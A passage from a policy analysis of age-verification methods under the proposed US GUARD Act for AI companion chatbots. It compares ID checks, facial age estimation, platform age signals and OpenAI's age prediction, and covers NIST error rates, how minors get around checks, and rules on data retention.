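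The other objection is that an estimate does not "determine" whether someone is an adult, since a person estimated to be 19 could easily be 17. This is a serious problem for a provider that relies on estimates alone and sets a low challenge age. It matters much less if anyone with an estimated age near 18 has to show an ID, so the committee's wording on combining measures helps age estimation more than any other method.

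Industry practice also supports treating facial age estimation as reasonable. An earlier version of Google's instructions for app developers listed it, along with government ID and credit cards, as an example of a "commercially reasonable method". Judges often consider industry practice when deciding what is commercially reasonable, though Google's list does not bind them.

Under the introduced text, it would have been harder for age estimation to qualify. The provider would have had to show that estimation alone worked "reliably and accurately", because it could not have fallen back on an ID check for doubtful cases. The authentication requirement would not have been an obstacle, since a live selfie relates to the user at least as directly as a licence does.

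Corby describes two ways to estimate age without using the face. One uses hand movements, with the image resolution too low to capture fingerprints. The other, still under development, uses heart recordings from health apps. Both would fall under (E), and a provider would need good evidence of how well they work before relying on them.

### Bank and card records

A bank usually knows its customers' ages because it had to identify them when they opened their accounts. In the most direct version, the user logs in to online banking and allows the bank to confirm that she is over 18. In other versions, she makes a tiny payment or identifies a recent one to show that she controls the account. The provider can receive a yes or no without seeing a balance or birth date, though if it runs a card check itself, the check will also involve the card number.

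A bank's confirmation of a user's age fits example (B) if the age information comes from identification the bank received. The bill as introduced did not mention banks, so the confirmation would have had to qualify as another reliable and accurate method, which it probably would have.

A credit card alone is weaker evidence of age than the bill's phrase "such as a credit card" suggests. A valid card number does not show who entered it, and American card issuers often let parents add a teenager to their account. The bill requires "age information" associated with the user's account, so a provider would do better to ask the issuer about the cardholder than to assume that a successful payment came from an adult. It is unclear whether a court would require this, because many companies treat the card itself as proof of age.

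Corby groups credit reports with bank data, but a credit bureau is not a bank where the user has an account. A check against its files would more naturally fall under (E).

### Ages held by Apple and Google

Examples (C) and (D) apply only to ages derived from verified identification. Apple or Google would establish the user's age once, and each app would get it from the phone instead of asking the user. This looks like the easiest option for everyone, but most of the ages that the two companies now pass to apps do not clearly come from verified identification.

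On an iPhone, an app can request the user's age range through a system called Declared Age Range. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the app specifies up to three age cutoffs, such as 13, 16 and 18. The phone may prompt the user for permission, then sends the app the user's range and how it was set, but never the user's birth date. An Apple account serves both the operating system and the App Store, so the signal could fit either (C) or (D).

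Apple's *Declared Age Range* warns developers that the data is based on what the user, a parent or a guardian declared, and that it "may be confirmed" with a payment method, a government ID or another method. Apple adds that developers alone are responsible for complying with the law.

An app can see whether Apple confirmed a user's age range, but no longer how. Apple used to return separate labels for payment checks and government-ID checks in certain regions. From iOS 26.5 it returns only self-declared, guardian-declared or confirmed, according to k-ID's *Apple iOS "confirmed" age signals are now accepted*. k-ID, which sells age checks to app makers, treats "confirmed" as verified. Doing so would be risky under the GUARD Act because the provider can't tell which check Apple ran. If Apple checked a government ID, the signal satisfies (C) and (D), but if it checked a credit card, it has received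 no "verified form of identification" and the provider would have to fall back on (E).

Google's equivalent for Android apps is the Play Age Signals service. *Understand age signals responses* sorts the service's responses into four tiers. The last column's comparison with the bill's condition is an interpretation.

| Google's tier | Basis for the age | Does it meet the condition in (D)? |
| --- | --- | --- |
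| A | The user gave an age, which Google may or may not have confirmed | No, because the app cannot tell whether anyone checked it |
| B | A parent or guardian manages the age | No |
| C | Credit card, email address, selfie assessment, government ID or tax ID | Only when the basis was a suitable ID, which the app cannot see |
| D | Government ID with a selfie assessment, or a digital ID | Yes, if the digital ID is government-issued or properly corroborated |

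A provider would want tier D but cannot get it in most of the United States. Google returns tiers C and D only where the law requires age verification, and gives Texas as an example. Elsewhere, Google returns tier A for an adult who has verified her age with a digital ID and chooses to share it, even though its records contain better proof of her age. It also returns tier A for a 14-year-old who gave Google a false birth year.

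Few accounts need a verified age. Google said in its spring 2026 guidance that only new Google Play users in certain states would have to verify their age or have a parent supervise the account. PPC Land reports that signals for Texas began with accounts created after 28 May 2026. Apple takes a similar approach. An Apple engineer wrote in *Declared Age Range API*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, that the company confirms account holders' ages "where required". California will require operating systems to pass an age bracket to apps from January 2027, but the bracket will be self-declared and so would not satisfy (C).

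The GUARD Act would accept a verified age from Apple or Google, but its duties fall on chatbot providers, and it would not require phone makers or app stores to check anyone's ID. The two companies might decide to apply their current Texas practices nationwide. Until they did, an AI companion that used their age signals would be relying largely on ages that users had entered themselves.

Apple's system also has practical gaps. It covers apps but not websites on a phone, and PPC Land reports that Apple does not require age assurance on Mac computers. Outside regulated regions, users can decline to share their age. Because the age is tied to the account, a child using her mother's unlocked phone may appear to be an adult.

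The weaker signals are still useful for turning away minors. If a phone reports that a parent has set the user's age at 13 to 15, the provider has little reason to doubt it and would be foolish to open a companion account. However, a phone's age signal cannot prove that a user is an adult.

The bill as introduced had no special category for these accounts. A provider would have had to justify the signal as a reliable and accurate method, and an unconfirmed age would have failed that test too.

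### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI uses age inference in ChatGPT, which it calls age prediction. The system uses the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they are active, how they use the account and how long it has existed. If it predicts that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT moves the account to a version called ChatGPT for Teens, which has more restrictions on sensitive content. Adults moved there by mistake can leave by verifying their age through Persona. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running predictions on the account.

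Age prediction requires no action from the user and no new document, because OpenAI already has the conversations. But OpenAI learns a further fact about the user, which some people may find more intrusive than showing an ID. In the reported text, age prediction would also have to qualify under (E).

The strongest doubt about inferring age from behaviour is that a provider has to verify new users when they sign up, before there is any behaviour to analyse. A reader made this point in a comment on Biometric Update's article about the system, and asked how many prompts it would take to reach 95% accuracy. OpenAI has said that it applies the safer settings when it lacks information, but that would not help a companion provider, which has to keep unverified users out.

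Testing suggests that the system also misses obvious cases. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by the children's media non-profit Common Sense Media, testers opened several accounts in autumn 2026 with a stated age of 19. Over seven days, they posed as young adolescents and sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Some testers said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version, and none of the testers had to verify their age.

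The test covered only a few accounts for a week, and OpenAI may need a longer history before it reclassifies anyone. The result still weakens the case for using this system to control access, because a provider most needs a correct answer when a new user claims to be 19 but writes like a 13-year-old. According to The Decoder, *The Wall Street Journal* had reported earlier in the year that OpenAI's system classed about 12% of minors as adults.

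OpenAI does not rely on age prediction where the law requires an age check. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* says that in Italy the company uses Persona, with a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI would probably do much the same in the United States if ChatGPT were classed as an AI companion under the Act.

Age prediction could have a supporting role. An account that has existed for three years contains far more evidence of the user's age than a new one. The reported text would let a provider restore a frozen account by any reasonable process, so a provider might try to use past behaviour without asking the user for anything. The introduced text would have ruled this out because it required "that the user provide age data". Under either version, a provider could use prediction to flag a supposedly adult account that now seems to belong to a child, and then demand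 stronger proof.

Other kinds of inference work at sign-up. Corby describes one in which the user gives an email address or phone number and enters a code to show that she controls it. The vendor checks whether anyone has used the address to lease a car, take out insurance or obtain credit, and infers an age from those records without reading any messages. Biometric Update's *Google begins rolling out age assurance in app store* reports that Google Play offers email-based inference from Verifymy, a British company. Another version accepts a work email address from an employer that issues addresses only to adults. Both versions could qualify under (E), but an old address proves little if a parent lends it to a child, and a young adult with no financial history may not pass.

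### Reusable and zero-knowledge credentials

A reusable age credential is a digital token that proves an age range to many services after one check. The user proves her age to an issuer by one of the methods above, and the issuer puts a signed token on her phone. When a chatbot provider asks for her age, she unlocks the phone and presents the token. The provider checks the signature and learns that she is over 18.

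Some credentials use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that shows a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A user could use her digital licence to prove that she was born more than 18 years ago without disclosing her birth date or name. In a "double-blind" system, the chatbot provider cannot identify the user, and the company that checked her age cannot see which chatbot she is visiting. Corby's examples include a European Union system that issues age tokens in batches so that services cannot easily link one use to another.

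In the United States, the best-supported private scheme seems to be AgeKeys, which builds on passkeys, the technology that lets people sign in with a fingerprint or face instead of a password. The OpenAge Initiative, which k-ID started, runs it, and Bloomberg Government lists Meta, Discord, Snap and Persona among its members. Each service can decide which original age checks and suppliers it will accept. This would be valuable under the GUARD Act because a provider could refuse tokens based on a facial age estimate and accept those based on an ID.

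Which example a credential fits depends on who issued it. A state's mobile driving licence is a government-issued ID, so it fits (A), and should still fit if the phone shares only that the holder is over 18. A private token does not identify anyone and would normally have to qualify under (E). The provider would then be accepting another company's check without seeing the evidence, but would still be liable if the process was inadequate. Dawson told Bloomberg Government that regulators have not approved any globally recognised standard for these tokens, so a provider cannot simply buy an officially approved one.

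The reported text also forbids providers and their age-check contractors from sharing age-verification data with "any other entity". A company that checks a user's age for one chatbot and then confirms it to another chatbot's provider might break this rule. A token stored on the user's phone is safer because the user presents it directly and no company passes on the data.

### Birth dates and shared devices

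Both Senate texts rule out the method most websites have used for years, asking users to tick a box or enter a birth date. The reported text excludes a process that relies "solely" on either, so a provider can still ask for a birth date as a first step, for instance to turn away children who answer honestly, as long as it checks the remaining users by another method. A birth year that the user gave Apple in a phone's settings should not be enough either if nobody checked it.

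Under the second exclusion, a provider may not treat a user as an adult because they share an internet address, device identifier or other technical indicator with someone who has already proved they are an adult. Without this rule, one parent's age check could give every child who uses the family laptop access to AI companions. The rule covers only the inference that a user is an adult, so a provider could still use technical signals to detect fraud or accounts that seem to have been passed to someone else.

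Badly designed credentials might not count as reasonable age verification. A token that works for anyone holding the phone is close to a hardware identifier, and a sibling could use it as easily as its owner. Requiring a fingerprint or face to unlock the token would make it much easier to defend as reasonable, but would not stop an adult from unlocking it and handing over the phone.

The table shows how each method fares under both texts. No court or regulator has ruled on any of these methods. The results for the introduced text also hold for the House bill. They assume that the provider uses only the method or pair of methods in that row.

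| Method | Example in the reported text | Introduced text | Reported text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID document with selfie match | (A) | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Photo of an ID, no selfie match | (A) | Doubtful, since nothing ties the ID to the user | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Bank confirms the customer is an adult | (B) | Probably qualifies | Qualifies if the bank took the age from an ID |
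| Card number or payment alone | (B) or (E) | Doubtful | Arguable |
| Operating-system age derived from an ID | (C) | Probably qualifies | Qualifies |
| App-store age derived from an ID | (D) | Probably qualifies | Qualifies |
| Apple "confirmed" or Google tier C, exact method unknown | (C) or (D) if from an ID; otherwise (E) | Doubtful | Arguable |
| Unconfirmed age from an Apple or Google account | None | Fails | Fails |
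| Facial age estimation alone | (E) | Doubtful | Arguable with a high challenge age; weak without one |
| Facial age estimation, then an ID for doubtful cases | (E), then (A) | Fails unless every user does both | Probably qualifies |
| Age prediction from chatbot use | (E) | Fails on its own, since the user must provide age data | Fails at sign-up; arguable for long-standing accounts |
| Inference from an email address or phone number | (E) | Doubtful | Arguable |
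| Mobile driving licence | (A) | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Private reusable age credential | Usually (E) | Depends on the original check | Probably qualifies if it began with an ID and only its owner can unlock it |
| Birth date or tick-box alone | None | Excluded | Excluded |
| Device or internet address shared with an adult | None | Excluded | Excluded |

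## How accurately age checks separate adults from minors

The reported text puts no number on "reasonable certainty", but two recent sets of rules for social media give percentages. According to Biometric Update, the final rules under New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts algorithmic feeds for minors, take effect on 25 January 2027 and limit the share of minors whom a check may pass as adults. Meta's 2026 settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, quoted by EFF (2026), sets separate limits for checks that Meta buys from other companies and checks that it develops itself.

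| Age | New York: most who may pass as adults | Meta, bought-in checks | Meta, its own checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 1% | 3% | 7%, then 5% after two years |
| 14–15 | 2% | 3% | 7%, then 5% after two years |
| 16 | 8% | 10% (ages 16–17 together) | 14%, then 10% (ages 16–17 together) |
| 17 | 15% | 10% (ages 16–17 together) | 14%, then 10% (ages 16–17 together) |

Passing a minor as an adult is a false acceptance, and failing to pass an adult is a false rejection. Every limit in the table is on false acceptances. EFF, which opposes the settlement, points out that the settlement sets no limit on false rejections and leaves adults whom Meta mistakes for teenagers to appeal. New York tests for false rejections when it certifies a method each year, according to Inside Privacy. Before the rules were final, KGI (2025), an institute at Georgetown University, urged the state to balance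 accuracy against availability because some methods have high error rates.

Neither set of limits would bind a court applying the GUARD Act. A provider could still cite them as evidence that American regulators will tolerate one in ten 17-year-olds passing as adults. An opponent could answer that minors may use a social media feed in a restricted form, whereas the bill bars them from AI companions altogether.

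### Why average error says little about 17-year-olds

Companies that sell facial age estimation often advertise its mean absolute error, which is the average gap in years between estimated and true age, whether the estimate was too high or too low. If the software estimates that one 17-year-old is 20 and another is 16, the gaps are three years and one year, so the mean absolute error is two years.

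The mean absolute error of an age-estimation program does not show how often it overestimates minors' ages by enough to let them in. Suppose two programs each estimate the ages of four 17-year-olds. The first estimates that all four are 19. The second gets three right and estimates that the fourth is 25. Both have a mean absolute error of two years. If the provider admits anyone who appears to be at least 18, the first program lets in all four and the second lets in one. If the minimum is 25, the first lets in none and the second still lets in one.

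Age-estimation programs with similar average errors can differ widely in how often they accept people who are too young. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested such programs for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On one set of photographs of 18- to 24-year-olds, programs from Yoti and the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology had mean absolute errors of 3.3 and 3.2 years. But Yoti's program judged 6.7% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, while Neurotechnology's judged 16.9% to be. In February 2026, Biometric Update reported that a program from another company, ROC, had one of the ten lowest average errors for most demographic groups but ranked 25th on false acceptances at ages 17 to 22.

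The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing body, has said that publishing mean absolute error alone is inadequate. For checks that return a yes or no, it recommends publishing several rates together, including the share of people passed as adults who really are adults.

### What NIST found

Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers without examining how it works. The test uses about eleven million photographs of people whose ages NIST knows. The photographs come from visa applications in Mexico, American police mugshots, interviews at US immigration offices, and border crossings. NIST (2026) still described these four sets in July 2026.

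The immigration-office photographs are close to ideal, with a plain background, controlled lighting and no glasses. The border photographs come from a webcam, often at an angle and in poor light, and are probably the closest of the four sets to a selfie taken in a bedroom. Programs were generally less accurate on them. For Yoti's July 2025 program, the mean absolute error at ages 18 to 24 was 3.3 years on the office photographs and 4.3 on the border ones. NIST did not test the software against make-up, disguises or deliberate attacks, or with users who can try again.

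The best results have improved quickly. When NIST published its first six results in 2024, Biometric Update reported false acceptance rates from 4.7% to 35.3% with a challenge age of 25. These rates evidently apply to 17-year-olds, since both figures match the results for that age on the office photographs. By 15 May 2026, the lowest rate was 1.7%, give or take a percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The German company Dermalog achieved that rate, down from 15.2% for its January 2025 program. On good photographs, the best software therefore mistakes roughly one 17-year-old in 60 for someone 25 or older. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining facial age estimation* that NIST updated its results again on 29 July.

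A provider's results could depend heavily on which product it buys. In the August 2025 edition of Hanaoka and colleagues' report, false acceptance rates for 17-year-olds ranged from 1.9% to 52.2% across 33 programs from 20 developers.

Errors also vary with age, sex and origin. Yoti's program passed 1% of 14-year-olds and 6.7% of 17-year-olds. Most programs passed girls more often than boys. Among 17-year-olds born in East Asia, Yoti's passed 12% of girls and 2% of boys. Some products also showed very large differences by region of birth, which NIST uses as a stand-in for ethnicity. Neurotechnology's first program passed 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa and 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. Regula's program, one of the most accurate, passed 3% of the first group and 0% of the second. Many of these groups are small, so the margins of error are several percentage points, and none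 of the six regions includes the United States or Latin America. Biometric Update reports that the gaps are narrowing in the newest programs.

If software tends to overestimate a group's ages, it protects minors in that group less well. If it tends to underestimate their ages, more adults in the group have to show an ID.

Vendors report better results than NIST does. In July 2025, Biometric Update reported Yoti's finding that its software correctly estimated 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds to be under 21, which means 0.7% would pass with a challenge age of 21. NIST tested a program that Yoti submitted the same month and found that an average of 3.3% of 14- to 17-year-olds passed even with a challenge age of 25. Part of the gap may come from the photographs, since Yoti's software normally works with phone selfies, and part from differences in the ages and origins of the people tested. Corby,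 of the industry's trade association, repeats Yoti's figure and gives a false acceptance rate of 2.1% for age estimation from hand movements, but doesn't state the ages tested. NIST's figures would be stronger evidence for a provider that had to defend its check in court.

### One million users at two challenge ages

Suppose a companion app has one million users, of whom 100,000 are minors spread evenly across ages 14 to 17. The app uses Yoti's July 2025 program, which was neither the best nor the worst in NIST's test, and sends anyone the program estimates to be younger than the challenge age to an ID check. For now, assume that every adult passes the ID check and no minor does.

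With a challenge age of 25, the program passes 1.0% of 14-year-olds, 1.7% of 15-year-olds, 3.9% of 16-year-olds and 6.7% of 17-year-olds. The average is 3.325%, so 3,325 of the 100,000 minors get in. The program also puts 9.2% of adults below 25, so 82,800 of the 900,000 adults have to show an ID. The other column repeats the calculation with the rates for a challenge age of 28.

| | Challenge age 25 | Challenge age 28 |
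| --- | --- | --- |
| Minors admitted | 3,325 | 925 |
| Adults sent to an ID check | 82,800 | 136,800 |
| Minors as a share of everyone admitted | 0.37% | 0.10% |
| Minors admitted if all 100,000 are 16 or 17 | 5,300 | 1,500 |
| Their share of everyone admitted | 0.59% | 0.17% |

Raising the challenge age by three years keeps out another 2,400 minors and makes another 54,000 adults show an ID, or about 22 adults for each minor. If all the minors are 16 or 17, the ratio is about 14 to 1.

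Most of the extra checks fall on young adults. Yoti's program would send 91% of 18-year-olds and 76% of 20-year-olds to the ID check at a challenge age of 25, and 98% of 18-year-olds at a challenge age of 28. NIST's overall figure for adults gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, so an app whose users are mostly in their twenties would send a far larger share of them to the ID check than the table shows.

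Better software can keep out about as many minors as a higher challenge age can. With Regula's program and a challenge age of 25, the app would admit 1,025 minors, nearly as few as with Yoti's program at 28, and would ask 113,400 adults for ID, compared with 136,800 for Yoti's. The weakest program in the test would admit 38,700 minors at 25. If New York's limits for ages 14 to 17 applied to these results, 14 of the 33 programs would meet them at a challenge age of 25, and 28 programs would meet them at a challenge age of 28.

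A provider's confidence that an admitted user is an adult also depends on the share of minors among those who try to get in. Few admitted users in the example are minors, partly because nine in ten of the people who tried were adults. If half the million were minors, the same program with a challenge age of 25 would admit 16,625 of them, and they would make up 3.2% of admitted users. A companion app that is popular in schools would therefore need a stricter check to be equally confident that its users are adults.

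A provider could cite the first column of the table to show that more than 99% of the people it admitted were adults, which sounds like reasonable certainty. An enforcer could cite the same column to show that one in nineteen of the 16- and 17-year-olds who tried got in. The test in the reported text is whether a method can determine that "the user" is an adult, which favours the provider's way of counting. But New York and the attorneys general who settled with Meta both counted the minors who get through, and the Attorney General might well do the same.

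### The Australian trial

Australia paid for a trial of age checks before it barred under-16s from social media. The Age Check Certification Scheme ran the trial, in which 48 companies took part. According to Biometric Update's *Takeaways from the final report on Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial*, the report unequivocally concludes that age assurance can work privately, efficiently and effectively.

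According to Biometric Update, the report describes a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, where estimates are least reliable. It recommends a buffer and says wrong decisions are extremely rare outside a reasonable one. NIST's results suggest that this is too optimistic for many products, since some programs estimated that more than a tenth of 17-year-olds were 25 or older. Australia also had a harder task than the GUARD Act would set. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has said current techniques separate adults from under-18s reasonably well, but far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old, Rijo reports.

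The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, re-analysed the trial's data and concluded that no system was both commercially viable and able to meet real-world needs. It says one recommended system would have treated over 40% of 10-year-olds as older than 16. If that is right, the trial's organisers overrated at least one product. This does not show that the others were as bad, and NIST's results make that unlikely.

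Paravision's *Australia Age Assurance Technology Trial Analysis* is much more favorable about the same trial. Paravision supplies face-analysis software to Persona, the company that checks ages for ChatGPT, and calculates that their joint system had the lowest mean absolute error in the trial, 1.56 years. That figure averages over all age groups, so it shows little about how many 17-year-olds Persona would pass as adults.

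### Age inference on chatbots

The Age Check Certification Scheme also found in the trial that indicators such as electoral enrolment, school year and transaction history could effectively support age inference. This finding does not apply to chatbots, because a record that someone is on the electoral roll is much stronger evidence of adulthood than a conversation about homework.

For chatbots, the only public error rate seems to be the one reported for OpenAI's age prediction, which classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would admit 12,000 minors in the example above, more than three times as many as Yoti's program with a challenge age of 25. There is no public figure for how many adults it classed as minors, and no breakdown by age. Without those, it is hard to tell whether the system is inaccurate or OpenAI set it to avoid mistaking adults for minors.

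The accuracy of age inference is hard to measure because providers seldom know their users' true ages. A provider can compare its predictions with the ages of users who later showed an ID, but many of them showed one only because the system had flagged them, so the sample would include few minors whom the system mistook for adults. The Meta settlement may produce better evidence because it applies error limits to Meta's own methods and, as Fortune (2026) reports, requires regular outside audits.

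### Documents make different mistakes

A genuine driving licence that belongs to the user shows whether they turned 18 today or will turn 18 tomorrow, which no face estimate can do. Its accuracy doesn't depend on the user's sex or region of birth.

A document check fails when the software misreads a blurred photograph, accepts a forgery or accepts a real document from the wrong person. It also turns away adults who have no suitable document. These failures depend little on how old a minor looks. A 13-year-old using her adult sister's licence may be as likely to pass as a 17-year-old doing the same, whereas facial estimation would stop nearly all 13-year-olds.

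In 2024 Patrick Grother, who leads biometric testing at NIST, said that facial age estimation was potentially as effective as checking the birth date on an ID. That is plausible if nobody checks who is holding the ID. A check that also matches a live selfie to the ID should do considerably better, although it may still confuse siblings who look alike. No public tables like NIST's exist for ID checks, because the number of minors who pass depends mainly on how many can borrow an ID and are willing to try.

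Borrowed IDs could matter more than the choice of challenge age. In the example, a challenge age of 25 sends 96,675 minors to the ID check. If one in twenty of them passed with someone else's document, a rate chosen only for illustration, that would add 4,834 minors to the 3,325 who passed the face check, for a total of 8,159. With a challenge age of 28 and the same rate of borrowing, the total would be 5,879. Raising the challenge age would then cut the number of minors admitted by 28%, compared with 72% if the ID check were perfect.

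### How minors get past a working check

NIST's error rates apply to people who look straight into a camera and have no stake in the result. A teenager who wants to use a companion chatbot can try to get around the check in several ways.

The simplest way for a minor to get around an age check is to use an account that an adult has already verified. Under its settlement, Meta must monitor accounts it has classed as adult and ask for another check if the user seems to be a teenager. EFF objects that this commits Meta to years of surveillance.

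A parent can also complete the check for the child, either because the parent approves of the AI companion or because the child has said it is for school. The document match and liveness test will both succeed, however accurate they are, because the parent is a real adult with a genuine ID.

Other users disguise their age with make-up, or submit photographs or synthetic video, which liveness tests are meant to detect. New York requires an age check to detect at least 98% of circumvention attempts, but laboratories can test only known methods. Meta's limits on false acceptances exclude circumvention, so a check could meet them and still be easy to circumvent.

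Some minors can pass an age check by trying again. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the programs on 1,991 daily self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, and even the steadiest programs' estimates varied by about two years, though he held the camera the same way each time. Yoti's program passes 6.7% of 17-year-olds when the challenge age is 25. If each attempt were independent, half of 17-year-olds would pass within ten attempts. The actual share would be lower, because someone who looks young in one picture will probably look young in the next, but unlimited attempts would still undermine the check. The Meta settlement requires a limit on attempts.

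### VPNs and the British experience

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so someone in Ohio may appear to a website to be in Norway. The best-known evidence of how people respond to new national age checks comes from Britain. From 25 July 2025, its Online Safety Act required pornography sites and other services with content harmful to children to use "highly effective" checks. Within a week, the Age Verification Providers Association said there were an additional five million age checks a day. In the same period, Proton, a Swiss VPN company, reported that hourly sign-ups from Britain had risen by more than 1,400%.

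Five million checks a day shows that adults will prove their age to see pornography, but it does not prove the industry's claim that most people will comply. The figure does not show how many minors were turned away, and one person may account for several checks. Nor does the 1,400% rise in VPN sign-ups prove opponents' claim that the law is easy to avoid, since a percentage rise means little without the number of sign-ups before it. Many of the new VPN users were presumably adults who did not want to show their face or ID to a pornography site, and their evasion does not harm children.

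Corby calls the idea that VPNs defeat age checks a "fallacy". He argues that a service can recognise many VPN users from their behaviour and from technical signs such as a browser's currency and time-zone settings. This is fair for careless users, but browser settings are easy to change. Detection also depends on whether the service has any reason to look for VPN users.

A companion chatbot provider would have more evidence of its users' locations than a pornography site that people visit without an account. Its users return for months, often pay with an American card, and may mention where they live. Because a federal law would apply in every state, users trying to avoid the age check would also have to appear to be abroad. The provider could remove the incentive to disguise one's location by checking every user's age, wherever they are, though this would impose an American rule on foreign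 users.

Blocking by location alone might not satisfy US authorities. Aylo, which owns several of the largest pornography sites, blocked visitors from Indiana instead of checking their ages. Biometric Update reports that the state is now suing the company, alleging that it misled the public about whether people in Indiana could reach its sites, because they still can with a VPN.

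## What happens to identity data, and who cannot prove their age

Most age checks put something sensitive in a company's hands, at least briefly, such as a photograph of a licence, an image of a face or a bank's confirmation that a customer is an adult. The U.S. Senate's reported text sets rules for this data that bind both providers and the vendors that check ages for them. Each company must:

- collect only the personal data that is "minimally necessary" to verify that a user is an adult or to "maintain compliance" with the Act;
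- protect the data against unauthorised access;
- use industry-standard encryption whenever it transmits the data;
- keep the data no longer than is "reasonably necessary" for the same two purposes;
- never share, transfer or sell the data to "any other entity".

The introduced text had nearly the same rules but applied them only to providers, as the House bill still does. A vendor that lost licence scans would not have broken those rules, although the provider that hired it could have been liable.

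The rules in the reported text still have gaps. The encryption rule covers data in transit and leaves stored data to a general standard of "reasonable data security". No rule limits how a provider may use the data while lawfully holding it, so a provider could use birth dates to target advertisements. The rules also cover only age-verification data, not the conversations that follow.

### The ban on transfers

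The bill lets a provider hire a vendor but bans transfers of data to any other entity. The introduced text applied the ban only to the provider, so the vendor counted as another entity. A provider that received a photograph of a licence could not have forwarded it to the vendor, and would have had to send users to the vendor's own page. The reported text applies the ban to the provider and its vendor together, so "any other entity" can mean anyone except those two. A court would probably read it that way, since otherwise the permission to hire vendors would be of little use.

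A vendor may itself rely on other organizations, such as a cloud company to store images or a state motor vehicle agency to confirm that a licence number is genuine. Checking with the agency is a good way to catch a forged licence. A court could treat the cloud company as part of the vendor's operation, but the state agency is clearly a separate entity.

The ban is also hard to reconcile with the bill's own examples of acceptable evidence, which include ages held by banks. A bank that contracts with a provider to confirm customers' ages arguably becomes a vendor and could not confirm the same customers' ages to anyone else. The drafters can't have intended this. A court could avoid it by holding that the ban covers only data a company gathers for the provider, not records it already had.

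The ban could harm reusable age checks most. If Persona followed it literally, a woman who had proved her age for one companion app would have to show Persona her licence again for the next. This would create a second copy of her licence, even though the ban is meant to protect her. A token on her own phone avoids most of this repeated checking and copying. Corby describes one such scheme, AgeAware, in which the user chooses the method and supplier, and the token stays in a web app on her device.

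Congress could solve most of the problem with an exception for suppliers and for transfers that the user requests. If it doesn't, the Attorney General could probably clarify the phrase by regulation.

### How long companies could keep the data

A company needs a licence photograph for a few minutes to verify someone's age. The words "maintain compliance" could justify keeping it for years.

Providers must "periodically re-verify" accounts, at intervals that the bill does not specify. Since a verified adult will still be an adult, a second check mainly helps detect whether someone else, such as a younger brother, now uses the account. A provider could keep the original selfie and compare it with a new one, or delete everything and make the user start again. EFF made this point about the introduced text and argued that both options carry major privacy risks. Starting again is safer because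 it leaves nothing to steal between checks, but it is more trouble for users.

Providers also need evidence to defend themselves, because federal law generally gives the government five years to sue for a civil penalty. A provider accused of admitting a 15-year-old would want to produce the adult licence she borrowed, so its lawyers may advise keeping every image for the full five years. A court might well find this unnecessary, since a record of the date, method and result should be enough to show that the provider followed a reasonable process. But a provider may lose a case if it deletes images too early, and it will probably face no consequences for keeping them too long unless they leak.

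Some companies have already done this without being legally required to. *Part A*, the main report of Australia's government-funded Age Assurance Technology Trial, describes "concerning evidence" that providers were guessing at what regulators might later want. Some were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified their age.

Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, cites a stricter Arizona law on adult websites that forbids keeping the evidence used in an age check. The GUARD Act has no such ban, and the Attorney General might not be able to add one, because a fixed deletion deadline could count as a requirement that the Act does not expressly authorise.

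### Whether an age check has to leave a record

Critics of the bill argue on privacy grounds that age checks create records of who people are, and that those records leak or somebody demands them. Because people tell companion chatbots things they tell nobody else, they expect adults who know about this risk to hold back or stay away.

Not every age verification method has to record a user's identity, although EFF argues that a system must "determine and record who you are" to verify your age. Facial age estimation can run on the user's own device, so the image never has to leave it. The chat service Discord now uses this design. According to Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ*, nobody stores the video selfie, vendors delete IDs after reading the age, and the vendor cannot connect a user's identity to a Discord account.

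Users have to take much of this on trust. EFF points out that the platforms' software is closed and that audits are limited. Fortune (2026) reported that information submitted during a test of Persona on Discord could be stored for up to seven days. Discord later said that Persona did not meet its requirement that face estimation happen entirely on the device. Corby's answer is certification, in which independent auditors test vendors against published standards for security, privacy and accuracy.

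Even in a double-blind design, where neither company can link a user's identity to the chatbot she uses, somebody has to establish her age first. Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, makes this objection to the European Union's app, which shows websites only a cryptographic proof of age but needs a government ID or similar credential to set up. The objection is strong if a new company photographs the user's licence and keeps the image, but much weaker if a state or bank that already knows her birth date issues the credential, because nobody then has to copy her documents again.

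Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* claims that the bill "builds a national identity database of every chatbot user". The article describes the bill as introduced, and even that version did not create a central database. Each provider or vendor would hold its own records. But if a few vendors did most of the checks, a breach at one could expose users of many chatbots.

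The reported text leaves most of the stronger protections to the companies:

| Protection | Status under the reported text |
| --- | --- |
| Collecting no more than the check needs | Required |
| Encrypting data in transit | Required |
| Encrypting stored data | Not mentioned, but "reasonable data security" may require it |
| Deleting ID images straight after the check | Allowed; required only if "maintain compliance" does not justify keeping them |
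| Estimating age on the user's device | Allowed |
| Double-blind checks | Allowed |
| Independent audits | Allowed |

An enforcer could argue that the rule on minimal collection requires more than this, because collecting a 50-year-old's licence is not "minimally necessary" if a phone can estimate her age without sending her image anywhere. But the bill also names identity documents as an acceptable method, so a court would more likely apply the rule within whichever method the provider had chosen. A company checking a licence could then record that the user was over 18 but not her home address.

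### Leaks of identity documents

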